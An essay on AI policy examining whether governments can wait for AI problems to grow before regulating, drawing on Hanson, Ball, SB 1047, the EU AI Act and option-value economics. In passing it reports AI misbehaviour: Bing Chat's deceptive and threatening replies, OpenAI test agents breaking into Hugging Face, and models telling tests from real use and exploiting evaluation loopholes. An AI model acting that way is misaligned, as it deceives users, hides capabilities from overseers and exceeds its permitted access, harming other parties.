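# The "lagging capability" view of AI risk and whether policy can wait for problems to grow

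## What does the view claim, and who argues for it?

The lagging-capability view is that problems from artificial intelligence (AI) become serious only when they are large, and that governments can wait until then to address them. Hardly anyone uses the label, but some economists, legislators, investors and AI researchers hold versions of the view, often as a reason to oppose a particular bill. Their opponents answer that a fast-growing problem may leave too little time to act between when everyone takes it seriously and when it does severe damage.

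The case of Bing Chat illustrates the disagreement over whether a harmless AI failure deserves attention. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell describe it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, in February 2023. It was usually helpful, but it gave some users angry, deceptive or openly threatening replies. Nobody was harmed, because a program that writes text in a browser cannot carry out a threat. Microsoft fixed the fault and never published a report on it, which dismayed many AI researchers. An account of the technical and institutional choices behind the behaviour would have helped them, because companies were racing to build agents, AI systems that take actions by themselves, and an agent with the same fault might be able to carry out its threats.

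### Capability, deployment and harm

Whether an AI problem counts as small depends on whether one measures capability, deployment or harm. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Deployment is the spread of AI systems into actual use, which may lag capability by years. Harm is the resulting damage, which can lag both.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, gives evidence on capability, deployment and harm. On capability, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. On deployment, they count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems, with adoption probably still under 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. On harm to employment, they find no overall effect so far, only some signs of falling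 demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations such as writing.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who once advised the White House on AI and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, pointed to the same gap in October 2026. He told an audience at Harvard that if believers in rapid displacement had heard five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). One explanation, from Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that AI's wider effects depend on adoption and other bottlenecks, which better models may remove less easily than people assume.

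That lag is probably the strongest argument for waiting, but it varies from one harm to the next. Thousands of firms have to reorganise their work before a million people lose their jobs to AI, whereas a cyberattack needs only one attacker. Ball himself observed in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the damage from a cyberattack depends on the size and value of the target, and not necessarily on the attacker's skill. A modest gain in capability can therefore cause a very large loss with almost no deployment in between.

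### Two readings and five premises

The thought that AI problems matter once they are large supports two quite different pieces of advice.

One piece of advice drawn from the view is that policy should leave today's problems alone until they have grown, because they are still small. This would rule out early action, meaning rules, spending or restrictions that a government adopts before anyone has observed serious harm.

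The other is to focus now on what today's narrow problems will become, because the future problems will matter more. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), comes close to this view in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His reasons are the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment, and neither requires much harm to have happened yet. A milder example is the scope of the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects; for 2026, Bengio and his co-writers narrowed it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability. They present this as a division of labour with a United Nations panel and don't judge which problems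 matter more.

Five premises lie behind the two readings:

1. Harm grows with capability and deployment, and it is small now.
2. The growth will be visible.
3. A response begun then will arrive in time.
4. Later action is better informed and cheaper.
5. Work on small problems now does little for the large ones.

The advice to wait depends on all of the first four premises. Premise 3, which people most often assume without stating, compares two intervals. Lead time (*L*) runs from the first usable sign of a problem to when its harm becomes severe. Response time (*R*) runs from the decision to act to when the measure takes effect. If officials spend time *D* deciding whether the sign is real, waiting works only when *D* + *R* < *L*. Premise 5 instead rules out the reply that Microsoft could have learned something from Bing Chat that would be useful for the agents of 2026.

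People who say "look ahead" can drop premise 3, and usually do, because they worry that a late response will fail. They rely heavily on premise 5 instead. If work on small faults teaches engineers and regulators how to handle large ones, then neglecting the small ones is a poor way to prepare for the future.

### The argument from ordinary technology

The fullest case for waiting comes from the economist Robin Hanson, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. He starts from a default scenario in which AI develops as other broad technologies did, such as energy and transport. Many competing suppliers would sell systems of similar ability at similar prices, and ability would rise gradually, no faster than customers could put it to use. People would deal with most problems as they appeared rather than try to anticipate them far in advance.

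In such a world, Hanson argues, AIs would harm people mostly as people now harm one another, through their roles as employers, landlords, politicians or soldiers. Competition limits what each can get away with, since a tenant, for example, can move out. He thinks the same limits will apply as AIs take over these roles, so AI will make matters worse only if it weakens competition as a check. He sees little reason to expect that, because a clever AI will have clever AIs as rivals and humans will have AI advisers.

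Hanson treats loss of control the same way. If the AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to collect passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its resources. But owners and governments have long faced the risk that managers and generals would stop answering to them, and Hanson thinks the usual ways of handling that risk mostly work. He adds that one person's loss of control over their own firm is hardly a threat to others. Where bystanders are at risk, as with cars, planes and nuclear plants, he considers liability insurance adequate.

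The remaining question is timing, and Hanson gives two reasons to wait. First, engineers have usually controlled systems by knowing in detail how those systems did concrete tasks, and nobody yet has that detail for AIs that fill such roles. Second, money earns a return, so a sum invested now buys more analysis later. Hanson gives no rate, but at an assumed real return of 5 percent a year, a dollar grows to about $2.65 in 20 years and about $1.16 in three. The second reason is therefore strong if the large problems are decades away and very weak if they are close.

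Hanson says that unusually lumpy progress would change his mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk, expected that a few key insights might carry one team's system far beyond all the others. Hanson replies that lumps in narrow fields average out over wide ones, and that "mental tasks" are a very wide field. When he wrote, the leading systems were close to each other in ability, and none seemed at all inclined to mount a coup. He doesn't mind if small groups with small budgets explore a scenario he considers improbable, but he objects when most people who take the long-term future seriously treat it as the default.

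Two of these steps look weaker in late 2026. In July hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as The Harvard Crimson noted in its account of Ball's lecture. One company's loss of control led to an intrusion at another. Liability might still make OpenAI pay for the damage, but the incident weakens the claim that losing control is mainly the owner's own concern.

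The other weakness is that gradual progress can still be too fast for legislatures to keep up with. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's safety strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Like Hanson, they expect no large jump in general capabilities if computing power and research effort increase gradually. But they make no assumption about how fast progress will be in calendar time, because AI that automates research could speed up the research effort itself. Hanson's argument depends on the stronger assumption from his opening scenario, that abilities rise no faster than customers can absorb them, and he defends it much less than he defends the claim that progress will be gradual.

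### The quarrel over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California's legislature in February 2024. The bill would have imposed safety requirements on the developers of the most expensive AI models and made them liable for catastrophic harms, on the order of $500 million in damage. It covered no model then available to the public, and for that reason Ball called it premature in his 2024 essay. He argued that clearer evidence would let legislators fit the law to real risks and would probably prompt the federal government, which he thought the better regulator, to act. He also objected to the precedent of regulating emerging technologies for speculative dangers.

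To the charge that waiting would be too late, Ball replied with a list of everything one would have to believe:

- Models will leap from harmless to catastrophic.
- The dangerous ones will be out of control, because someone releases them openly, guards them badly or builds them with malice.
- Governments will stay indifferent throughout, for perhaps 6 to 18 months.

All three had to hold, and he found only the leap really believable. He stressed that the US government had taken radical control of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and that under the Defense Production Act it could seize an AI company's computers and other property.

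The list demands more than it should, because a government can act late without being indifferent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Ball's own window closes after eighteen months, and California took fifteen to get from the veto to a law in force, even though its legislature had already passed one such bill and its governor said he wanted action.

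Ball has since come to accept more regulation, but he still holds the view. He had already told the Lawfare podcast in 2024 that making companies be open about their safety plans was a good idea. By September 2025 the new reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had impressed him enough that he backed SB 53, which requires large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk but lets them choose the safeguards. In an interview that month with Robert Wiblin, he still held that nobody can govern the technology until its shape is clearer, and that early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement. He made exceptions for transparency rules, whistleblower protection, and well-defined threats with known technical remedies, such as some in biosecurity and cybersecurity. In February 2026, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he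 opposed binding safety standards because he doubted that officials could write good ones, but he suspected that within a year or two it would be time for independent experts to verify AI companies' claims about their own safety.

Washington intervened in June 2026. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, over security fears, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had apparently gone to only a few US companies at the government's request. He called this a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. The government had moved about as abruptly as he predicted in 2024, but without the better-informed rule he had expected waiting to produce. A government can therefore act quickly enough to satisfy premise 3 and still fail premise 4. In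 the October lecture he said he expected incidents to worsen and much of AI governance to be "built in a state of crisis". He offered this as a forecast and did not withdraw his 2024 argument, but it is a drawback of waiting that the earlier essay did not account for.

Newsom probably does not belong in the waiting camp, although critics often put him there. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In remarks reported by Courthouse News, he said that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, in which case a law about large ones would give the public a false sense of security.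 He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems first, and he appointed a group of experts to produce it.

The group reported in June 2025. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes its recommendations as mostly mirroring the policies Newsom had just vetoed, though they notably left out liability. The state thus waited over a year for a narrower law, which industry fought less hard. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The argument for restraint has moved to the federal level, where Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, urges the incoming Congress to pass light-touch legislation. But he too wants a law that deals with core concerns.

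### How much evidence, for how binding a rule?

Days before Newsom's veto, seventeen researchers made the case in more general terms. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) asked that "highly committal policy" rest on evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard". They define neither phrase, but their general point is that stricter rules need stronger evidence. They also want researchers to study marginal risk, the danger an AI model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

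They would delay binding rules but speed up everything that helps a government know when those rules are needed. They thought much riskier models were likely in the near future, so they called for early-warning mechanisms "as soon as possible", both in laboratories and outside them. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a demonstrated capability, to candidate responses. Someone who believed premise 2, that growth will be visible anyway, would have less reason to propose these measures.

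The follow-up, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2025), goes further by examining how policy can produce evidence. Rishi Bommasani, Arora and eighteen colleagues published it in *Science*. Bommasani told Stanford HAI in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that the aim is to avoid paralysis while good evidence is lacking. He suggested more openness from companies, outside tests before release, and legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith. He conceded that people have used the demand for evidence to stall regulation before. Governor Newsom's experts took a similar position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and interpreted "evidence" broadly because the field still has no rigorous science of evaluation.

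Casper and colleagues collect several statements from others who set a higher standard of evidence or say less about how to meet it. Representative Zoe Lofgren and others wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado opposed departing from existing regulation until somebody understands the marginal risks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from AGI.

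Casper and his co-authors think that a high bar for evidence distorts policy even when the people who set it are sincere. Companies disclose what suits them, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented failure until it happens. A government that waits for evidence can therefore make the evidence harder to get. They also report that five of the 2024 statement's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, some of which regulation might affect. These ties are a fair reason to read the statement warily, but they do not refute it. The two groups have similar views on what to do next, since both want governments to get more information from AI developers. Bommasani and Casper also served together in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

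### The evidence dilemma

In that survey, Bengio and colleagues give the problem its usual name, the "evidence dilemma": AI systems gain capability quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. "Acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", they write, while "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". They recommend no particular policy, but one of their findings is evidence against premise 2. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

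Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind limit their paper to severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They write that for such risks "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild", so preparation has to start before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities involved. The law professor Matthew Tokson reached a similar conclusion about regulation in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). Where a technology carries a real but unquantified chance of catastrophe, he recommends a "maximin" rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Ball would presumably answer that a society locked into the wrong rules is also a bad worst case, and maximin by itself does not determine which is worse.

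DeepMind's rejection of waiting does not cover every risk. Shah and colleagues work on risks for which they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and they leave "even more speculative risks", such as goal drift and the novel dangers of superintelligence, to future research. They think this is acceptable because they expect capabilities to grow without large jumps, so tests on each generation of systems can expose mistaken assumptions before the next several generations arrive. They therefore rely on something like premises 2 and 3 for the most distant problems, though they concede that automated research could leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react".

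## When does it pay to wait for more information?

Premise 4 of the waiting view, that later action will be better informed and cheaper, is often true. But delay is worthwhile only if it brings information that could change the decision and the better decision is still available when that information arrives. Economists worked out these conditions half a century ago while studying forests.

### Option value

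The option value of waiting is the benefit of postponing a hard-to-reverse decision until more is known. Two papers introduced the idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land when the outcome is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that replacing each uncertain value with its average leads a planner to make too many irreversible decisions, even if the planner is not risk-averse.

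The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with made-up figures for a forest that may hold valuable genetic information. If it does, waiting and then keeping it is worth 320, while waiting and then clearing it for farmland is worth 140. If it does not, keeping it is worth 60 and clearing it is still worth 140. Someone who can wait for the answer can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, instead of committing today to one choice for both. The option value is the gain from this flexibility, and it is zero if the delay brings no new information.

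Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper held only that irreversibility counts against a project, whose benefits may still be large enough to justify it, as Fisher and Hanemann point out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). Later economists disputed how widely the result holds when the choice is one of degree, such as how much land to clear. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher defended it in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) and judged the real exceptions "somewhat special". There is less evidence on how much the effect matters in practice. The OECD chapter cites an estimate by Bulte and colleagues for forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

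The 1974 papers supported postponing an action, such as building the road or clearing the land, rather than postponing a rule against it. Applied to AI, the argument supports slower deployment wherever deployment is hard to undo, which usually requires a rule. Someone who wants to postpone the rule has to show that the rule itself is hard to undo.

It is sometimes better to wait for more information before acting. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, identifies two irreversibilities with opposite implications for timing. A power company that installs scrubbers on its chimneys cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years, and damage to ecosystems can be permanent, which is a reason to act sooner. Delay can also permanently deny people benefits, as when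 a patient dies before a diagnostic system that could have helped is approved.

In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means more delay. One of his numerical examples concerns a pollutant that never decays. At a given level of random fluctuation, the policy becomes worthwhile once the stock of pollutant passes 6.74 million tons; when the fluctuations are four times as large, the threshold rises to 16.21 million. This happens because he assumes that adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, whereas a short period of inaction adds only that period's emissions. He concedes that treating every cost of a policy as unrecoverable may be extreme. For AI, the assumption about inaction is just as doubtful. If a developer releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so one more month of inaction may lead to far more than a month's damage.

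### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI problem has a probability of 0.2 of being serious, and is otherwise harmless. Acting now costs 10 and prevents the harm. Waiting costs nothing at first and reveals the truth. A serious problem then costs 35 in all, for the late response and the damage done in the meantime. If by then it is too late to act, it costs 200. Call the probability of being too late *q*. The expected cost of waiting is

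0.2 × [35(1 − *q*) + 200*q*] = 7 + 33*q*.

If *q* is zero, the expected loss is 7 from waiting and 10 from acting now, so the option of waiting is worth 3. This gain comes from the 80 percent of cases in which nobody needs to act. It shrinks as *q* rises and disappears when *q* reaches about 9 percent.

Early action may also destroy something useful. Suppose it destroys benefits worth 5 whenever the problem is harmless. Its expected loss is then 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14, and waiting has a lower expected loss as long as *q* is below about 21 percent.

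In premise 3's terms, *q* is the probability that deciding and responding take longer than the lead time (*D* + *R* > *L*). It should also include the chance that the evidence does not reveal a serious problem until it is too late. Premise 4 therefore offers little to someone who doubts premises 2 and 3, because better information does not help a government that can no longer use it.

The thresholds move a good deal when the assumptions change:

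| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if *q* is below | The same, if early action also destroys benefits worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 21% |
| Probability of a serious problem is 0.1 | 39% | 67% |
| Probability of a serious problem is 0.3 | Never cheaper | 6% |
| Being too late costs 2,000 | 0.8% | 1.8% |

People who accept the same arithmetic can still reach opposite conclusions if they estimate the risk differently. At *q* = 0.2, someone who gives the problem a 10 percent chance of being serious should wait, and someone who gives it 30 percent should act, whether or not early action destroys benefits. In the last row, where the possible loss is 2,000, a government has to be at least 98 percent sure of being in time before waiting makes sense, which is why talk of catastrophe changes the discussion so much. Accounting for Hanson's point that savings earn a return would lower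 the 35, noticeably if the delay lasts decades and hardly at all if it lasts two years.

Most of what governments can do falls between acting fully and doing nothing, the two options compared so far. At *q* = 0.2, and with the lost benefits included, those options cost about the same: 13.6 for waiting and 14 for acting. A preparatory step, such as training a team of inspectors, might cost 2 and cut *q* to 0.05. The expected cost would then be 2 + 7 + 33 × 0.05 = 10.65, well below both. Governments could still wait, and the wait would be less likely to end badly. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing transformative AI, argues along similar lines, without the numbers, that the stakes and the uncertainty are both great enough to justify building "governance capacity" now.

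Preparation is not always worth its cost, though. Each percentage point taken off *q*, the risk of being too late, saves 0.33, so a step that costs 2 has to lower *q* by at least six points. If *q* is already under 6 percent, such a step costs more than it saves, even if it eliminates the risk.

### Does learning call for slower adoption or faster?

The worked example assumes that waiting reveals the truth but does not include a mechanism. Two economic models of AI adoption make opposite assumptions about how waiting does so, and they lead to different advice.

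Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. They set the probability of disaster at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so as to include lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, after 20 years on average. It then does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector that uses the technology, and half of those sectors cannot switch back.

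In this model, the planner learns only from the passage of time. As long as no disaster occurs, the planner's estimate of the danger, μ, falls at a rate of 0.05 × μ(1 − μ) per year. It starts at 20 percent and falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The planner lets a sector switch once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from a disaster it cannot escape. The sectors with the least potential for damage switch first.

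On these figures, the best path is very slow. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it improves 1.8 points faster. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful, and because a few years' delay takes little from total output when future output is growing so quickly. This result holds only for large damages. Where a disaster would do less damage to a sector than the technology produces there, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

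The calculation assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, which may understate the loss from delay. If one puts Acemoglu and Lensman's figures into their formula, the first sector in the slower-growth case switches after about 18 years. By then the new technology is only about 11 percent better than the old, so the economy has not given up much by waiting. If AI is already far better than the alternative at some tasks, the economy gives up more from the first day of a delay. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that go into the calculation.

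Private firms in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems if officials knew enough to set it. If they don't, a government can still improve on the free market by forbidding the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. In this model, society can wait and learn only if the government restrains adoption early, which is the opposite of the lagging-capability view's policy lesson.

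*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which people can discover a harm from AI only by using it. The chance of discovery equals the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period, so adoption is partly an experiment.

Some invented figures show how much the chance to learn matters. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is dangerous, also a harm of 4, and that the planner gives the second period 0.9 times the weight of the first. If society cannot learn from the first period, full adoption is worthwhile only when the probability of danger is below 25 percent. If it can learn and then stop, the threshold rises to about 39 percent. The planner can accept an expected loss in the first period because society will continue into the second only if AI proves safe.

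If adoption cannot be undone, the prospect of learning more makes optimistic planners more cautious and pessimistic planners more willing to try AI. With the same figures and a 20 percent probability of danger, a planner who cannot learn would adopt AI everywhere, while one who expects to learn would limit first-period adoption to about 69 percent of the economy. At 28 percent, the planner who cannot learn would not adopt AI at all, while the one who expects to learn would try it in about 42 percent of the economy.

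The advice therefore depends mainly on whether information comes from time or from use, and then on whether adoption is reversible. If information comes from the lab, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, there is no reason to adopt early for the sake of learning, and where adoption is irreversible there may be good reason to hold back. Gans calls this assumption "lab learning". Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge the issue. They chose the assumption for simplicity, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they suggest studying experiments in a few sectors in later work.

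Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction in 1985. An oil company learns whether there is oil off the coast of California by drilling for it, but biologists can learn whether rainforest plants have medicinal uses by studying them where they grow, without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second kind of case was more common in environmental decisions. They also asked how much development it takes to get the information, which matters for Gans's model. If a few exploratory wells are enough, the value of learning justifies only those wells, not an oilfield. In Gans's model, a trial in 5 percent of the economy has only a 5 percent chance of exposing a harm. A well-designed trial ought to have a much better chance, which would weaken the case for rapid general adoption.

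Both kinds of learning occur with AI. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, the costs of misinformation, the disruption of education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use. That seems right, because these effects depend on how millions of people respond. A school can find out in a week that a chatbot writes passable essays, but it takes much longer to find out whether pupils stop learning to write. Before release, however, testers can learn a good deal about a model's ability to break into computers, and general deployment would be a reckless way to find out the rest.

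Gans's case for speed also depends on someone being able to stop adoption. A government that follows his model has to watch for harm as adoption proceeds and be able to reverse course, so the response time in premise 3 matters here too. He suggests that governments invest beforehand in ways to limit the damage, such as computer security and social insurance, and in institutions that can react faster. He finds that when adoption is reversible, such spending makes rushing to adopt less valuable, because there is less harm to discover and avoid.

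### Collingridge's dilemma and the EU's AI Act

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that waiting provides better information but often makes control harder. He called this the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people know too little about its effects to control it well. By the time its effects are apparent, it is often too deeply embedded in society and the economy to control easily. A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, attributes the late loss of control to "constituencies" with an interest in the technology continuing.

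Collingridge did not think that better forecasting was the answer. He wanted people to make decisions they could reverse and correct, and to keep technologies controllable even in wide use. His case studies look at what makes mature technologies rigid, including competition, large scale and long lead times. (By lead time he meant the time it takes to build something, not the warning interval *L*.)

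The European Union's AI Act is a good test of the dilemma because its drafters started early. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, report that the original 2021 proposal is over 100 pages long but never uses the words "large language model", "transformer" or "generative". It classified AI systems by their intended use, and counted uses in education and law enforcement among the high-risk ones. It put no constraint on agents. Early American state laws were even narrower. A 2018 California law dealt with undisclosed bots in sales and elections, and a 2019 Illinois law dealt with AI that assesses video interviews. Bryan and Teodoridis explain that policymakers at the time worried mainly about discrimination and state surveillance. Those were real problems, but others dominated the debate three years later.

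In *A Moving Target*, the AI policy writer Leicht recounts how the drafters then tried to catch up by adding provisions on general-purpose models at the last minute. These set thresholds based on the computing power used in training and imposed duties that apply before release. Developers then changed their methods again, getting more out of models by letting them compute for longer while answering, and releasing improvements in quick succession. The training thresholds and pre-release duties suited these methods badly, and a further document, the Code of Practice, had to adjust the rules. Leicht thinks California's SB 1047 would have had the same trouble, since its thresholds would no longer reliably identify the most advanced models.

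In late 2025, the European Commission announced plans to revise the EU's AI Act, which had not yet fully come into force. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, an essay by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review, mentions the widespread view that the Trump administration had pressed for the revision, especially to loosen the rules on very large American AI companies.

This history is good evidence for the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. The drafters knew too little in 2021 and missed the most important development of the next two years. The evidence for the second half is mixed. Collingridge would have predicted the pressure on behalf of large AI companies, which grew as the companies did. But the Europeans had an unfinished bill to amend when general-purpose models arrived, so they could regulate the models sooner than if they had started from nothing.

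It still shows a gap in the worked example, which assumed that early action prevents the harm. Suppose early action has only an even chance of working, and a failure leaves society where it would have been had it waited. The expected cost of acting early is then 14 + 0.5 × (7 + 33*q*), and waiting has the lower expected cost unless *q* exceeds about 64 percent. The possibility that early action fails is the best argument for premise 4, much better than the general observation that information improves with time. It applies most strongly to detailed rules for a particular technical design, because a change of method can make them irrelevant.

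Acemoglu and Lensman face the same difficulty. They favour stricter rules for riskier uses, and cite the European proposal as an example. Such rules work if officials can tell beforehand which uses are dangerous. A general-purpose model makes that harder, because the same system can draft a school worksheet and look for weaknesses in a bank's software. Acemoglu and Lensman do add that governments should update such rules as the technology improves.

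A bad early rule can also last. Bryan and Teodoridis write that researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules came to favour the same designs. Light-water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, though even in the 1950s they were not thought the most promising for either safety or efficiency. Development of molten-salt reactors is only now recovering. Bryan and Teodoridis conclude from this and other cases that governments should restrict AI developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable, and should otherwise lean towards holding them liable after harm occurs.

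Regulators may be only partly to blame for the reactors. Gans cites earlier work by Bryan, who attributes the industry's path to choices made on military criteria. If so, the industry could have settled on a poor design even without the 1962 policy, because a large early customer can entrench a design as effectively as a regulator can. Gans expects something similar in AI, where market pressure and the race to beat established benchmarks concentrate effort on a few designs. He recommends public funding for neglected designs, so that a safer alternative exists if the dominant one proves harmful.

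### The regulator's option

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting* from the American Enterprise Institute, uses option value to argue against new AI laws. He thinks a widening gap between fast-moving technology and slow-moving government, a common complaint, is often a reason to wait. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. He argues that regulators hold something similar because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. On this view, the flexibility lost by making a new rule counts against it.

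Rinehart adds that AI would still be regulated while policymakers waited. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, and also points to consumer protection, product recalls and a body of court cases. He concedes that flexibility for regulators means legal uncertainty for companies, which is why some technology firms ask for federal legislation, but he thinks badly drafted state laws would be worse.

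The argument is sound but incomplete, because it counts only the benefit of waiting. In the worked example the flexibility is worth 3, or 7 if early action destroys benefits, but we still have to subtract 33*q*, and Rinehart gives no estimate of anything like *q*. He responds to worries about waiting by saying that existing tools are robust. That is plausible for fraud or discrimination using AI, since existing law already covers those wrongs. It is less plausible for an agent that has escaped its developer's control, because a recall works only if someone can still find and withdraw the product. On existential risks he writes that "detection is more important than prevention". But detection helps only if a response follows in time, and somebody has to pay for it before there is anything to detect, so his claim supports spending money now.

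Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue in The Regulatory Review that "not acting is not just a pause but a decision", because society develops in one direction or another in the meantime. They compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before anyone begins to clean up. During a delay, companies choose designs, customers come to depend on them, and more people gain a reason to oppose change. A regulator who returns to the question three years later faces a different and probably harder problem.

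They are nearly as critical of confident early regulation. They recall that the authorities of the first railways worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. They reply that a government gets more than one attempt, because legislators can amend a law when they understand the problem better. This reply is weaker than it looks, as they partly concede, because agreement on rules is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence counts against them. They propose building revision into regulation from the start. If that worked, acting early would be less irreversible, because officials could easily correct the rules.

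Leicht says he could not tell the US government what comprehensive AI law to pass, because he does not know which technical methods will prevail. Yet he opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 to 1. He argued that action might become urgent at any time and that some useful measures, such as transparency rules, do not depend on the technical details. Option value supports his opposition to the moratorium, because a state that holds off on a bill can still pass it next year, and the moratorium would have taken that choice away.

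## How small is a growing problem when the response must begin?

Premise 3 of the waiting view is that a response can begin once a problem is plainly serious and still arrive in time. Whether that is true depends on how fast the problem grows and how long the response takes. For steady growth, a short formula combines the two.

### The formula

Suppose a problem doubles in size every *T* months and does severe harm once it reaches a critical size *C*. One doubling time before that moment it is half of *C*, two doubling times before it is a quarter, and so on. If a response needs *R* months to take effect, the problem will double *R*/*T* times in the meantime. The response therefore has to begin while the problem is no larger than

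*C* × 2^(−*R*/*T*).

The problem also keeps growing during the deciding time *D*, so officials have to notice it before it reaches *C* × 2^(−(*D* + *R*)/*T*). This is equivalent to the earlier condition, *D* + *R* < *L*. If the first usable sign appears when the problem is a fraction *s* of its critical size, the lead time is *L* = *T* × log₂(1/*s*). For example, if a problem doubles every seven months and becomes noticeable at 1 percent of its critical size, officials have just under four years' warning.

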